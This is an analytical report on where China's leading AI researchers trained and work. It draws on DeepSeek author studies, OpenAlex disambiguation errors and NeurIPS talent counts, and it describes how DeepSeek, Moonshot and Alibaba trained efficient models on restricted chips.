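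OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists the signals its software uses to identify authors: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and, where available, ORCID numbers. A graduate who joins a new AI company may change institution, co-authors and topic at the same time, leaving the software little but the name to match. OpenAlex warns that it can merge several people into one profile or split one person across several.

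The timing of the first study was also unlucky. In *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, Priem (2024) told OpenAlex users in October that importing ORCID records had introduced errors, including some that attached a paper to the wrong co-author. He called the bugs relatively rare but said that each mistake could cause others. The repair was due in January 2025, and Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025. Such errors have continued since. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) reported in May that OpenAlex appeared to have merged an author named Miaosen Pang with a biomedical researcher.

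Published tests of OpenAlex give very different error rates. *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases* (Shi, Deng and colleagues, 2024) compared several databases with verified publication lists for 825 Chinese scientists. OpenAlex had the lowest accuracy, at 51.2%, against 85.2% for the commercial database Scopus. Shi and colleagues concluded that researchers can't yet use the databases' author profiles directly for large studies. The sample is relevant because 65% of the scientists had American doctorates and about half later worked in mainland China. But Shi and colleagues found OpenAlex profiles by searching for full names, which produced about a hundred times as many candidate papers as the other databases did, so some of the error may come from the search.

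Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found that of 900 Chinese scholars, 87 had more than one profile and 72 had none. In information science and electronics, profiles included over 90% of the papers they should have, but also papers by other people, which Zhao and Chen attribute to identical names. In the field closest to DeepSeek's, merging different scholars' work is therefore probably a bigger problem than splitting one scholar's work across profiles. Zhao and Chen built their reference lists with a language model, which will have made some mistakes, and *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) notes that their paper is still a preprint.

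Other evidence is more favourable to OpenAlex. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which the database scored about 0.82 out of a possible 1. It also reports a hand check of 100 machine-learning researchers' profiles, 96% of which contained only the right person's work. Those researchers published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, and the study used other sources to help identify them.

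*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found an OpenAlex profile for a "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, but judged that such errors had little effect on its overall results. That may be true of averages across a whole field, but a study of 201 careers is more sensitive to such errors, because a single paper attributed to the wrong person can make a home-trained author appear to have American experience.

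### Which way the errors push each figure

If OpenAlex merges a researcher's profile with that of a namesake abroad, the record shows a foreign stay that never happened. A real stay can also be missing from the record, either because OpenAlex split the researcher's profile or because the researcher published nothing while abroad, which may be common among engineers with a foreign master's degree.

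| Headline figure | If namesakes abroad are merged in | If real stays abroad are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Home-trained share: 55.2%, later 53.5% | Too low | Too high |
| Home-trained core authors: 10 of 31 | Too low | Too high |
| Authors with a US affiliation: 49, later 80 | Too high | Too low |
| US stays of only one year: 31 of 49 | Could be either | Could be either |
| Average citations of US-affiliated authors: 4,108 | Probably too high | Uncertain |
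| Mobile authors who ended up in China: 70.3% | Could be either | Probably too low |

One-year stays are especially hard to interpret, because the same record can result from a student's real visit or from a single paper assigned to the wrong person. Merging an author's record with that of a namesake who had a long American career would instead create a false long stay.

A more serious problem with the citation figure is that OpenAlex could merge different people's records. If it merged a home-trained engineer's record with that of a cardiologist in Boston, the engineer would be counted in the US-affiliated group, with the cardiologist's citations included. Such errors would make that group look more accomplished even if American training made no difference.

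For the 70.3%, the effect depends on where the namesake last published. The merged profile looks like that of a returnee if the last paper was published in China, or of someone who stayed if it was published in the United States.

Even a moderate error rate would change the main result. Ninety of the 201 authors in the first study had a foreign institution on record. If a third of them were really home-trained and their foreign records were false, the home-trained share would rise from 55% to 70%. Unrecorded stays abroad by 30 of the 111 authors recorded as home-trained would cancel out that increase. Zhao and Chen's results, and the conflicting records for well-known members of the team, suggest that false records of stays abroad are more common than missing ones. Counting annotators creates an error in the opposite direction, because it raises the home-trained share even though they aren't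 researchers.

### What a hand search found

Instead of using the database, Allen took the people DeepSeek's papers name as core contributors, added those marked as having left the company, and searched for their personal pages and professional profiles. His list also had 31 people, but they were a different group from the Key Team. He found educational information for 22 of them.

Twenty of the 22 had earned every degree Allen could find at universities in China, including one in Hong Kong. The exceptions were Zizheng Pan, who had a doctorate from Monash University in Australia, and Xingchao Liu, who had one from the University of Texas at Austin. Peking University had awarded nine of the group's 23 graduate degrees. Every core contributor to R1 whom Allen could trace had studied only in China. Zegart and Johnston name four core contributors to both R1 and an earlier coding model, and list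 a foreign affiliation for all four in their data.

Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Allen counted degrees, so he did not count a contributor's time at Stanford as a visiting student as foreign education. Zegart and Johnston's method would count it if it led to a paper. Such visits may explain part of the gap between Allen's 91% and the one-third in the 2026 core group, but they cannot explain Xie's eight years in Los Angeles or Liang's repeated moves across the Pacific.

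Allen's sample is small, and he could not trace nine of the 31. But even if all nine had foreign degrees, 20 of 31, or 65%, would still have studied only in China. Tech Buzz China, which follows individual careers, likewise describes DeepSeek's core research team as entirely China-educated. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese universities educated most of DeepSeek's leading researchers, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek has a large and unusually accomplished group with American experience.

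Allen also checked whether these researchers had received American training indirectly, through their professors. Eight of the 13 advisers he identified had earned all their degrees in China, though he had expected them to have studied in the West. The other five had studied in the United States, Japan or Singapore, and two of them now teach at American universities.

### Other Chinese labs

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance or Alibaba's Qwen team, although their researchers' names are often available. Interconnects' *China's Top 19 Open Model Labs* counts 177 contributors to Qwen3, and LLMpeople's *Moonshot AI* lists 353 people at that company. The Moonshot list includes career details for some people, such as a researcher with a doctorate from New York University, but does not give the share who studied in China. Matching these names to OpenAlex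 would raise the same problem of distinguishing researchers who share a name.

Tech Buzz China covers researchers at ten labs and reports that about 63% have a "China-school signal". That figure can include returnees who took a first degree in China, and people without the signal may have no education on record, so it doesn't measure the home-trained share.

Information on founders and executives is better, and it suggests that DeepSeek is unusual. All four of Moonshot's founders studied at Tsinghua, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI* (2025), but its chief executive also has an American doctorate. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces Zhipu to Tsinghua's computer science department. StepFun's chief executive previously worked at Microsoft. Founders' careers are weak evidence of where their staff trained, but they are a reason not to assume that DeepSeek's share of home-trained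 researchers is typical.

Microsoft's role also makes "home-trained" harder to interpret. WireScreen found that 16 of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI had worked for the company, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998. Tech Buzz China calls the lab the largest foreign influence on the people it tracks, but notes that most of the lab's staff are Chinese. Someone who studied at Tsinghua and then worked at the lab could count as home-trained despite having learned to do research at an American company. A US visa restriction would not have affected that person's training, because all of it took place in Beijing.

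### From one company to a country

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese lab can build strong models with a team that studied mostly in China, but its example doesn't establish how many more such teams the country could staff. The V3 paper lists only about 150 people in research and engineering, and a country of China's size might find that many in a few excellent departments even if the rest of its universities were mediocre. DeepSeek's home-trained share is also high partly because of its hiring policy. Allen reports that Liang deliberately looked for graduates of Chinese universities, and he cites a report of pay offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates.

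The data are even less suitable for estimating how many Chinese researchers return from the United States. Everyone in the sample wrote papers for DeepSeek, so a Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and joined OpenAI could not appear in it. Even if 95% of Chinese students trained in the United States stayed there, most people at DeepSeek with American experience would still be returnees. The 70.3% figure therefore can't support the claim that the United States is failing to retain the researchers it trains. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started from researchers rather than from a Chinese employer, and found in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers had stayed.

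Whether DeepSeek's home-trained share is 42% or 70% matters more for visa policy than for chip policy. A lab that relies on a small group of American-trained researchers could have been weaker if they had never gone abroad or never come back. DeepSeek's author lists don't show who had the important ideas, so the lists are not enough to determine how much the lab relies on such researchers.

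## Counts of where leading AI researchers study and work

To estimate how many teams like DeepSeek's China could staff, or how many Chinese researchers return from the United States, analysts need a sample that isn't drawn from the staff of a Chinese employer. Most use researchers who publish at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading annual machine learning meetings. In 2022 far more of these researchers worked in the United States than in China, but by 2025 more worked in China. Nearly all of those working in China had earned their first degree there.

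### How conference authors came to stand for elite talent

The method grew out of two small counts of oral presentations, the few papers that the organisers choose for a talk. Jeffrey Ding found that 14% of authors with papers among the 2017 talks were of Chinese origin, but only 1% worked at Chinese institutions. Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, found that ten of the 113 authors in the 2018 talks were Chinese-born, and all ten were at US institutions or about to join one. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), by a colleague of Ma's, extended the search to the other accepted papers. About a quarter of their 3,824 authors were Chinese-born, and roughly a third of these worked at Chinese institutions, though that estimate came from a sample of only 69 people.

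Joy Dantong Ma also found that about 100 authors in 2009 had taken their first degree in China, compared with nearly 1,000 in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*. The largest jump came in 2018, after China published a national AI strategy and many second-tier universities opened AI programmes.

Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee then built MacroPolo's first Global AI Talent Tracker from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. According to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, they chose NeurIPS because it is large and selective and covers the areas behind much of the AI boom. The conference accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019 and about a quarter in 2022. On that basis, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and those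 who give talks as the top 2%. This inference is loose because an acceptance rate covers only the papers that people chose to submit, so it is weak evidence of how their authors rank among all researchers.

MacroPolo's staff drew papers at random and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. They recorded each person's first degree, highest graduate degree and current institution, and used the country of the first degree to represent the person's origin. They assigned current country by location rather than employer, so a Tencent researcher in the United States counts as working there, and someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as working in China. The 2018 count had treated the Microsoft employee as working for an American institution.

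### The counts from 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China. They published the new results in September 2026 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
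| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 percentages come from Sheehan and Zhuang, who also give slightly different figures for 2022 (42% in the United States and 28% in China). Graduate students may be counted differently in the two sets. Both show the same trend, and the changes between 2022 and 2025 are too large to be sampling error. China's share rose by about 14 percentage points and the US share fell by 12, while MacroPolo put its margin of error at seven.

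The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rise in Chinese-origin researchers working in China to more jobs in the country's AI industry and tighter US visa rules. Damien Ma described Chinese pay as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). That may be true for the most sought-after people, but Epoch AI's salary estimates for junior researchers show a large gap.

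China still supplies many more of these researchers than it employs. The Carnegie Endowment reports a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China "in 2025" and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States. These figures match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, so they do not appear to count moves made during a single year. For China, the difference is (0.406 − 0.57) × 10,280, or about −1,690, which is consistent with the reported loss given the rounded percentages. The United States had 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

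### The origin of researchers working in China

The same figures show how many of the elite researchers working in China took their first degree there. Chinese-origin researchers made up 57% of the 2025 sample, and 69% of them worked in China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the share of the whole sample working in China more exactly, as 40.6%. Therefore:

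0.57 × 0.69 / 0.406 = 0.97

About 97% of the elite researchers working in China in 2025 took their first degree there. The same calculation gives 97% for 2022 (0.46 × 0.57 / 0.271) and about 98% for 2019. The inputs are rounded percentages, which alone could put the 2025 result anywhere from 95% to 99%. Even so, there is little doubt that China's pool of elite researchers grew while the share who took their first degree in China hardly changed.

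Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 26% of all NeurIPS authors in 2022 to 39% in 2025, and two changes contributed about equally to the increase. A larger share of NeurIPS authors started out in China, which alone would have raised the figure to 32%. The proportion of these Chinese-origin authors working in China also rose, from 57% to 69%, which accounts for the rest. Chinese-origin researchers working abroad fell only slightly as a share of all authors, from 20% to 18%.

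The US share fell even though the number of authors there almost certainly rose. The 2022 sample had 4.7 authors per paper, which suggests about 12,500 authors at the whole conference, compared with 25,677 in 2025. If the samples are representative, the number of authors working in the United States rose from about 5,800 to 8,800, and the number in China from about 3,400 to 10,400. The 2022 estimate counts authors with several papers more than once, so the true growth may have been larger.

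However, not everyone with a Chinese first degree is home-trained. The 97% includes returnees such as Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's American-trained founder. Measuring how far China depends on such returnees requires following individuals over time.

### How many Chinese researchers leave the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked researchers from the 2019 sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at a US institution. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Given the sample size, the true proportion who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%. That range includes the past rate of about 90% for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate and stayed long term, so there is no clear sign of an exodus.

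Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for US companies and 40 are professors. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang, whose departure gave China one of its leading labs. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that such people take tacit knowledge with them, including a sense of which research questions are worth asking.

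Johnston and Zegart report in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* that most of DeepSeek's authors with a US affiliation are now in China, but their sample began with a Chinese company's authors. Starting there can greatly overstate the share of US-based researchers who go to China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers are working in the United States, and over the next six years 870 stay and 100 go to China. A Chinese lab hires 20 of those 100, and two of the 870 also contribute to its papers. The lab's author list would then include 22 people with American experience, 20 of them (91%) in China, although only 10% of the original group went there.

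For every ten researchers who go to China, 87 stay in the United States. Returnees will still outnumber those who stay on the lab's author list if a researcher in China is at least nine times as likely to write for the lab as one in the United States. The real ratio is probably far higher, because the company has its offices in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang's result is therefore the better guide to whether the United States keeps the researchers it already has. Everyone in the sample was in the United States by 2019, so the result doesn't cover researchers who never came or those who arrived later, after visa rules had tightened and Chinese labs had become more attractive places to work.

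Returning emigrants can explain only a small part of China's growth. On the rough totals above, about 2,500 Chinese-origin authors worked outside China in 2022, while the number working in China rose by some 6,800 over the next three years. Even if half of those abroad had come home, they would account for less than a fifth of the increase. Most of the newcomers must have been people who had not published at NeurIPS in 2022, although some could have studied abroad before their first NeurIPS paper.

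Data on doctorates give some idea of how many trained in China. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* covers 10,969 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or two similar conferences between 2020 and 2025, and groups them by the year in which they probably finished their doctorate. The 2015 group has 164 people and the 2025 group has 1,480, of whom 596 trained in China. About 79% of those with Chinese doctorates now work in China. People who train abroad tend to return only after seven to ten years, so more of the recent graduates may still do so. The site is at an early stage and doesn't define its sample very clearly, but its figures give reason not to treat the 97% as the share trained in China.

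### The size of the training pipeline

Conference authors are a small fraction of the people China trains. Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. These figures come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Damien Ma.

China has awarded more doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the United States since 2007, according to *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025), a report by ITIF, a think tank in Washington. China's annual total rose from 7,520 in 2000 to 50,970 in 2022, while the US total rose from 17,830 to 33,820.

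Official US figures put China's lead in science and engineering doctorates at 18%, compared with 51% by ITIF's count. *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026*, from NCSES, the federal agency for science statistics, gives 53,000 doctorates for China in 2022 and 45,000 for the United States in 2023. ITIF and NCSES probably include different fields. By both counts, China awards far fewer doctorates per person than the United States, since its population is about four times as large.

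Neither total shows how many people trained in AI. According to a note in NCSES's *S&E doctoral degrees awarded, by field and selected country* (2026), China's statistics count computer science under engineering, so there is no separate Chinese figure to compare. In 2024, people on temporary visas earned more than half of US doctorates in computing, engineering and mathematics, and NCSES reports that most foreign recipients of science and engineering doctorates stay in the US afterwards. The American supply therefore includes some Chinese-origin researchers at a later stage of their careers.

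Counts of active AI researchers are more relevant but less consistent. In July 2025 the research-data company Digital Science put China's number at 30,000, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). By November 2026 the company's figures were 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, 凤凰网 reports. China's 70% increase in 16 months probably reflects both real growth and a change in what the company counts. A different study, the *Global Artificial Intelligence Research Trends Report*, found that China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024.

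DeepSeek had about 150 people in research and engineering. Tencent had 992 AI researchers and Alibaba had 633, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025). The largest employers were the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 3,453, and Tsinghua, with 2,667. The supply also extends well beyond a few famous departments, since Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. Publishing papers is much easier than building a leading model, but with so many researchers at so many institutions, China is unlikely to run out of capable junior researchers soon.

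### What conference authors can stand for

Most people who publish at NeurIPS do not train frontier models. Training a large model takes engineers who prepare data, write software for particular chips and keep thousands of those chips running together. Many of these engineers never publish. MacroPolo acknowledged a debate over whether such engineers or elite researchers matter more to a country, but did not take a side.

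Publications may also have become a less reliable sign of who is building models. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that Google was the leading institution in the 2022 count, but that the top three in 2025 were Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. Google may have fallen partly because it publishes less of its work. If American labs are more secretive than Chinese ones, a count of authors understates the number of strong researchers in the United States.

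The two groups still overlap somewhat. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at the 2025 conference. It also found that many leading authors hold posts at both a university and a major AI lab. MacroPolo assigned such people to whichever institution provided the email address on the paper, so its figures can hide a lab's access to university researchers.

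The conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so its authors are a less select group than they were. The Carnegie Endowment still calls them the "Navy Seals" of the field, although there are now more than 25,000 of them. China leads in this larger group but may not lead among the very top researchers. In 2022 the United States was far ahead among authors whose papers were presented as talks, and the headline figures for 2025 do not count those authors separately.

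The change in sampling also makes the latest figures harder to compare with the earlier ones. MacroPolo looked up every author of a random set of papers. For 2025, Ma and Yang used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. They processed these histories with AI tools, and people checked the results. This method should avoid most of the confusion between researchers with the same name that affects OpenAlex. But the sample includes only authors with a full career history, about 40% of the total, who may differ from the rest.

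China leads the United States by 6.4 percentage points in the sample, but the two countries would be level if the United States led by a little over four points among the remaining 60% of authors. The claim that China has overtaken the United States is therefore less certain than the claim that it has greatly narrowed the gap since 2022, which would hold even if the sample were much more biased.

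The next count may be even harder to interpret. In March 2026 NeurIPS announced restrictions that appeared to exclude many Chinese organisations under US sanctions. It reversed the decision after four days and apologised, saying that it had meant to cover only a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that by then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and some Chinese scientists had refused to help oversee the review of papers. The China Association for Science and Technology ended its funding for scholars attending that year's conference and stopped accepting the conference's papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, according to its *Statement* (2026). If Chinese researchers sent their best work elsewhere in response, China's share could fall in the 2026 figures without any researchers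 moving.

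## What Chinese teams built with restricted chips

The technical reports that Chinese labs publish with their models are better evidence than researcher counts of how much the labs' researchers can get out of a chip, because they describe the methods and often the hardware and the savings. The most useful ones concern V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 is based. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later explained in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* which parts of the design were responses to that chip. The labs measured their own work and chose their own baselines, so the savings they report may be somewhat overstated.

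### Mixture-of-experts layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 of them in DeepSeek-V3. A conventional "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them.

1. A small router scores each of the layer's 256 experts on how well it suits the token.
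2. The token goes to the eight experts with the highest scores, and to one shared expert that processes every token.
3. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

V3 therefore has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense model with 72 billion weights and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion weights. Using fewer operations per token eases the most basic limit on a lab with few chips, the total amount of calculation it can do.

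If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold them are overloaded while the others wait. The usual remedy penalises the model for uneven routing, which can make it less accurate. DeepSeek instead added a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the correction for busy experts and raised it for idle ones.

A bigger drawback is that the experts do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens had to keep moving between chips. Mixture-of-experts needs less calculation but more communication, and Nvidia had slowed communication between H800 chips while leaving their calculation at full speed.

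### Overlapping communication with calculation

Each machine holds eight H800s. The link between chips in the same machine carries 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. In practice, an H800 gets about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction over that link and 40 over the network between machines. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication between machines would have taken about as long as the calculation.

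DeepSeek first reduced traffic between machines by sending each token to experts in at most four of them. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and the faster internal link then passes it to the right chips. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight machines, and it would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single multiplication across several chips and makes them exchange results constantly.

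DeepSeek then used a schedule called DualPipe to run most of the remaining data transfers while the chips were calculating. Training consists of a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. DualPipe divides the training text into small portions and pairs the forward pass of one portion with the backward pass of another, so the network can move data for one while a chip calculates for the other. It also feeds portions in from both ends of the chain of chips, so the chips at either end spend less time idle.

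These measures used extra memory and processing power. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's weights in memory. During training, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, or about 15%, had to manage communication instead of doing calculations. DeepSeek asked chip designers to provide separate hardware for communication.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most labs had trained their models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed. Using 8-bit numbers also halves the memory they take up and the traffic needed to send tokens to their experts, so the technique eased both the shortage of computing power and the slow links between chips.

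Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so if one number in a table is unusually large, scaling the table to fit it pushes the small numbers towards zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in groups of 128, or in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights, so that an outlier distorts only its own group.

A second problem was that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

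This second problem affects all of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, so American labs that wanted to train with 8-bit numbers on H100s would have had to deal with it too.

### Compressed attention memory

To write a new token, a model compares it with the earlier tokens in the conversation, a process called attention. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text each time, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer. In a long conversation, this cache fills the chip's memory, and the chip spends more time reading the cache than calculating.

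V3 has 128 attention heads, which each make their own comparison and would normally each need a key and a value. Instead of storing them all, V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers from which it can reconstruct them, and another 64 numbers that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes:

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

The dense Llama model needs about 516,000 bytes of memory per token. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, it would use 52 of a chip's 80 gigabytes, while DeepSeek's compressed model would use 7. Compression let DeepSeek serve more users with the chips it had, but it did not make up for a cut in memory, because Nvidia had not reduced the H800's memory.

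DeepSeek had introduced this method in V2 in 2024. It reported that V2 cost 42.5% less to train than its previous model and had a 93.3% smaller cache. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) repeats the cache figure. V3 added a small module that predicts one token further ahead. The prediction is right 80–90% of the time, which lets the model generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

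### What V3's training run cost

A common rule estimates a model's training compute as six operations per active weight per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The rule leaves out the comparisons that attention makes. With the count of 250 billion operations per token, the total is 3.7 × 10^24.

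DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800-hours for the whole run, including 2.664 million for pre-training, the first and largest stage. Dividing the operations by the pre-training time gives about 340–390 trillion operations a second for each chip. The team kept its chips reasonably busy, but reached only 35–39% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The share of the 8-bit peak would be about half that.

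DeepSeek-V3's training run cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure became one of the most widely quoted in the debate over chip controls, although DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, but the cost table doesn't list the cost of training that model.

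Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 12–23% of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. If V3's final run took a similar share at DeepSeek, the total compute cost, including that run, would have been roughly $25–45 million. OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 is far larger, but it covers a whole year and all its models.

### Learning from small experiments

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab can partly make up for a shortage of chips if its researchers learn more from small experiments. Chinese labs' reports show them doing this deliberately. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-size tests of every technique would have cost too much, so DeepSeek tested each one extensively on small models, made a few adjustments at large scale, and then combined all the techniques in a single full run. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier point in that run. This reliability is especially valuable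 to a lab that cannot afford to repeat a failed run.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team tested whether a design would become unstable at full size. The team trained moderate-sized models at four times the best learning rate, which provokes the same kind of failure. The previous design failed repeatedly in these tests, but the new one did not, and its full-size run then went smoothly.

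The same report gives examples of small tests that were misleading. One simplification hardly affected prediction error at first but made the model worse as training went on. The Qwen team also tried removing the information about word order from some layers, which seemed harmless throughout pre-training but made the model much more likely to keep writing without stopping after the later stages of training. Skill at small experiments reduces the need for compute, but some faults appear only in longer or more complete tests.

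### Newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

V3 still compared each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadrupled the computation needed for attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score and the model makes the full comparison only with the highest-scoring ones. If the model selects 2,000 tokens from a text of 100,000, it makes 2% of the full comparisons. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that the indexer's own work still grows with the square of the text's length, though each score takes much less computation than a full comparison. DeepSeek added the feature by continuing to train an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

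V4 went further by merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), after a text of one million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's operations to write a token and 10% of its cache. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's operations and 7% of its cache. The savings are smaller on short texts, so the method matters most for agents and reasoning models, which produce long texts.

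Sparse attention may have a drawback, since the model can overlook something that the indexer scored too low. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) notes that open models fell further behind the best closed ones around the time they adopted it. That is weak evidence that sparse attention caused the gap to widen, because American labs were also adding chips quickly then.

The reports give enough information to estimate the training compute of several models with the same rule of six operations.

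| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

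V4-Flash is the clearest example of progress in training efficiency. In DeepSeek's own tests, its pre-trained version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although training it took about a quarter less compute than the original V3 run alone.

By this estimate, Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) took slightly less compute to train than V3. Moonshot used a version of Muon, a method of adjusting the weights so that the model learns more from each token. K2's successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, choosing 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot reports an efficiency gain over K2 of about 2.5 times. According to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, that figure measures improvement in the model for a given amount of compute, so it does not mean that K3 took less compute to train. K3 needs more than three times as many operations per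 token as K2.

Alibaba reports the largest reduction in training computation. Its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion active weights, against 17 billion in the previous generation's flagship, and trained on about a third as many tokens. It needed about a ninth of the flagship's training operations, but scored higher on eight of 14 benchmarks and at most 2.6 points lower on the other six. Three-quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, so the computation in those layers grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

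The model also keeps 51 billion weights in the computer's ordinary memory and fetches them as needed. This leaves more room in the AI chip's high-bandwidth memory, which the export controls restrict. The benchmarks compare the two models after pre-training only, so they do not show whether the smaller one does equally well at long tasks as an agent.

### Moving to Huawei chips

All the savings on V3 came from work on Nvidia hardware, and the H800's limits were mild by later standards. Chinese engineers face a harder test in making domestic chips usable, above all Huawei's Ascend series.

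Software is a large part of the difficulty. To run fast, a model needs kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation and are tuned to a particular chip. Most existing kernels are for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a programming language that makes them quick to write. It also tested V4's method for running communication and calculation at the same time on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with good alternatives.

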